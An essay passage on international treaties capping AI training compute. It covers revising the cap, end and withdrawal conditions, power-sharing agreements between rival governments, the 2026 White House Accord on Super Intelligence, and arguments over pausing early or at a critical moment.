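A fixed cap therefore gets looser every year. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest a panel of experts that could revise the cap whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less computation. They point out that the European Commission can already update the computation thresholds in the AI Act without full parliamentary approval.

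Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods. If the ban worked, the cap would need few changes. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban is probably the part of their plan that scientists would resist most.

Under the draft, the head of a technical body could change the cap immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This rule favours whichever government wants faster progress, because that government could veto every reduction while better algorithms made the cap less restrictive. Drafters could reverse the advantage by making the cap fall by two-thirds every year unless both governments agreed to stop the reduction.

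States would therefore still have to negotiate regularly, perhaps once a year. But they would argue in a permanent body over one number and a list of methods, which should be easier than starting a new treaty for each invention. If the cap worked, it would also slow the AI research that makes it obsolete, so it would need revising less often.

### When the limits would end

Scher and colleagues want an agreement with no end date and think it might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting the limits once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the methods would work on much more capable systems, and governments can control misuse.

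Finke recommends a first period of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

He leaves the conditions until later because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. In one study he describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had made the first result the condition for raising its cap, the parties would have raised it too soon.

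If governments can't agree, the limits would end under Finke's plan but continue under the other. A government that wanted faster AI development would therefore have more bargaining power under Finke's plan. That may be necessary to get it to sign, since he expects signatories to want a way out if they change their minds about the risks.

He recommends four months' notice for leaving because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement had bought enough chips to catch up and started building, members could leave and resume work before it finished. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

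Scher and colleagues require a year's notice before a state withdraws, because it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that time. It is hard to imagine a great power doing this, since one that was leaving for fear of a rival would want those chips more than ever.

### Sharing power before anyone knows who will lead

Rivals could also reduce what each stands to lose without limiting the pace of AI, by agreeing to share power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such agreements are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. Until then, each government might promise to share as insurance against losing. A government with a clear lead would have little need for that insurance.

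MacAskill and Moorhouse's example compares a guaranteed 20% of everything with a 20% chance of getting it all. The average share is the same, so the choice depends on how much a government values each extra bit. Let *u*(*x*) be the value it places on a share *x*, with nothing worth 0 and everything worth 1. It prefers the guarantee if

*u*(0.2) > 0.2

A government that values every extra 1% equally is indifferent between the guaranteed share and the gamble, since *u*(0.2) is then 0.2. If it values each extra 1% less than the one before, it takes the guaranteed share. With *u*(*x*) = √*x*, for example, that share is worth about 0.45, and a guaranteed 4% would be as good as the gamble. With *u*(*x*) = *x*², the guaranteed share is worth only 0.04, so the government gambles.

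Risk aversion also protects the deal against overconfidence. Suppose five rivals each have a 20% chance of winning but believe their own chance is 30%. Governments that value every 1% equally would all refuse to share, but those that value a share by its square root would all accept unless they thought their chances were above about 45%.

How much a government values a larger share of the world's resources depends on what it wants. If it wants security and a high standard of living for its citizens, a fifth of a much richer world's resources might be nearly as good as all of them. If it wants to spread an ideology, twice the resources may be worth twice as much. A ruler who cares mainly about being supreme might see little value in any share that left a rival in place.

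Even if every government wanted the deal, they might not trust one another to keep it. Once one had won, it might be too strong for the others to punish, and no court could make it hand over their shares. The others would therefore need protection that did not depend on the winner's goodwill. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries for a similar reason, in case control collapsed.

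The United States and China could also install switches that let each disable the other's large chip clusters, an option Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft. Each government would have to trust that the other had no hidden chips and that nobody would use the switches in an unrelated quarrel. If they could establish that much trust, they could probably enforce a cap as well.

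A sharing agreement would not limit any weapon, so it would not replace the other treaties. It might make them easier to negotiate, since a government that doesn't expect a rival to overpower it has less reason to race.

### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

Some people building AI want it to develop more slowly. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible, according to Finke. Employees called for pacing AI development in a July letter, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for it in a September essay.

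A company or country can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes how President Trump's administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.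 This is a reasonable worry about any rule that only established companies can afford to follow, but it doesn't show that the safety concerns are wrong.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

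Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no legal force or penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around early February 2027.

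The White House then met the companies on 3 December and announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by then. These commitments are still voluntary.

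The accord does not limit the pace of AI, so a company could keep every promise in it and still train larger models as fast as it could buy chips. It also includes no Chinese company, and the American and Chinese talks on AI have so far concerned incidents and human control, not speed. Outside auditors could still be useful later, because a government that wanted to cap training would need people who understood how the companies work.

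### Lost benefits, concentrated power and a rush at the end

A cap would delay good inventions along with dangerous ones. If AI would otherwise have brought fifty years of progress in five, a five-year pause could lead to many deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, and that their draft encourages specialised AI for work such as drug discovery. This would preserve some of the benefits, but the more an exemption speeds up biology, the more it may also help someone design a pathogen.

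Whoever controls the cap would also have a lot of power. Under the draft, the United States and China would decide what AI everyone else could build, and countries outside the agreement would have little access to advanced chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or even bomb data centres to stop someone from developing superintelligence. A government could abuse these powers to protect its own lead.

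Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reason for some limit on private companies, but a weaker reason to trust two governments with that limit. Countries without a seat on the council would probably want more than the right to attend a review conference every three years.

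The end of a cap could also set off a rush. Finke warns that companies expecting the limits to lapse would prepare in advance. If the hardware for running models kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about a hundredfold in five years, and developers could immediately switch much of it to training. Growth would probably be slower, since a cap would reduce demand for chips. Finke would raise the limit gradually, and Scher and colleagues would let the council restrict chip production. Both measures depend on the agreement still working at the end, but a rush is most likely if it collapses.

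### Pausing early or at the right moment

Carl Shulman, who wrote about arms control and intelligence explosions in 2009, is among those who think an enforced pause is less useful than caution at the right time. Researchers can learn more by studying a dangerous system than by guessing about one that doesn't exist yet, and by the time such a system exists, AI could help with the research. If this is right, a few months' delay near the critical point might do more good than several years' delay now, and governments would be wise to save their political capital for that later delay.

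Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone would recognise the critical point. They also argue that waiting makes a pause harder to enforce, because chips spread, governments may build secret data centres, and a dangerous model, once it exists, needs controls on its use. Their first point gained some support in autumn 2026, when even METR and Anthropic, with unusually good access to the evidence, could not be sure whether AI had already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

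Both sides have reason to want the tools for checking a pause ready in advance. Scher and colleagues expect it will take another two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report on their own use even when a government is secretly trying to interfere. If a government started this work only at the critical moment, the chips would not be ready in time for a pause of a few months.
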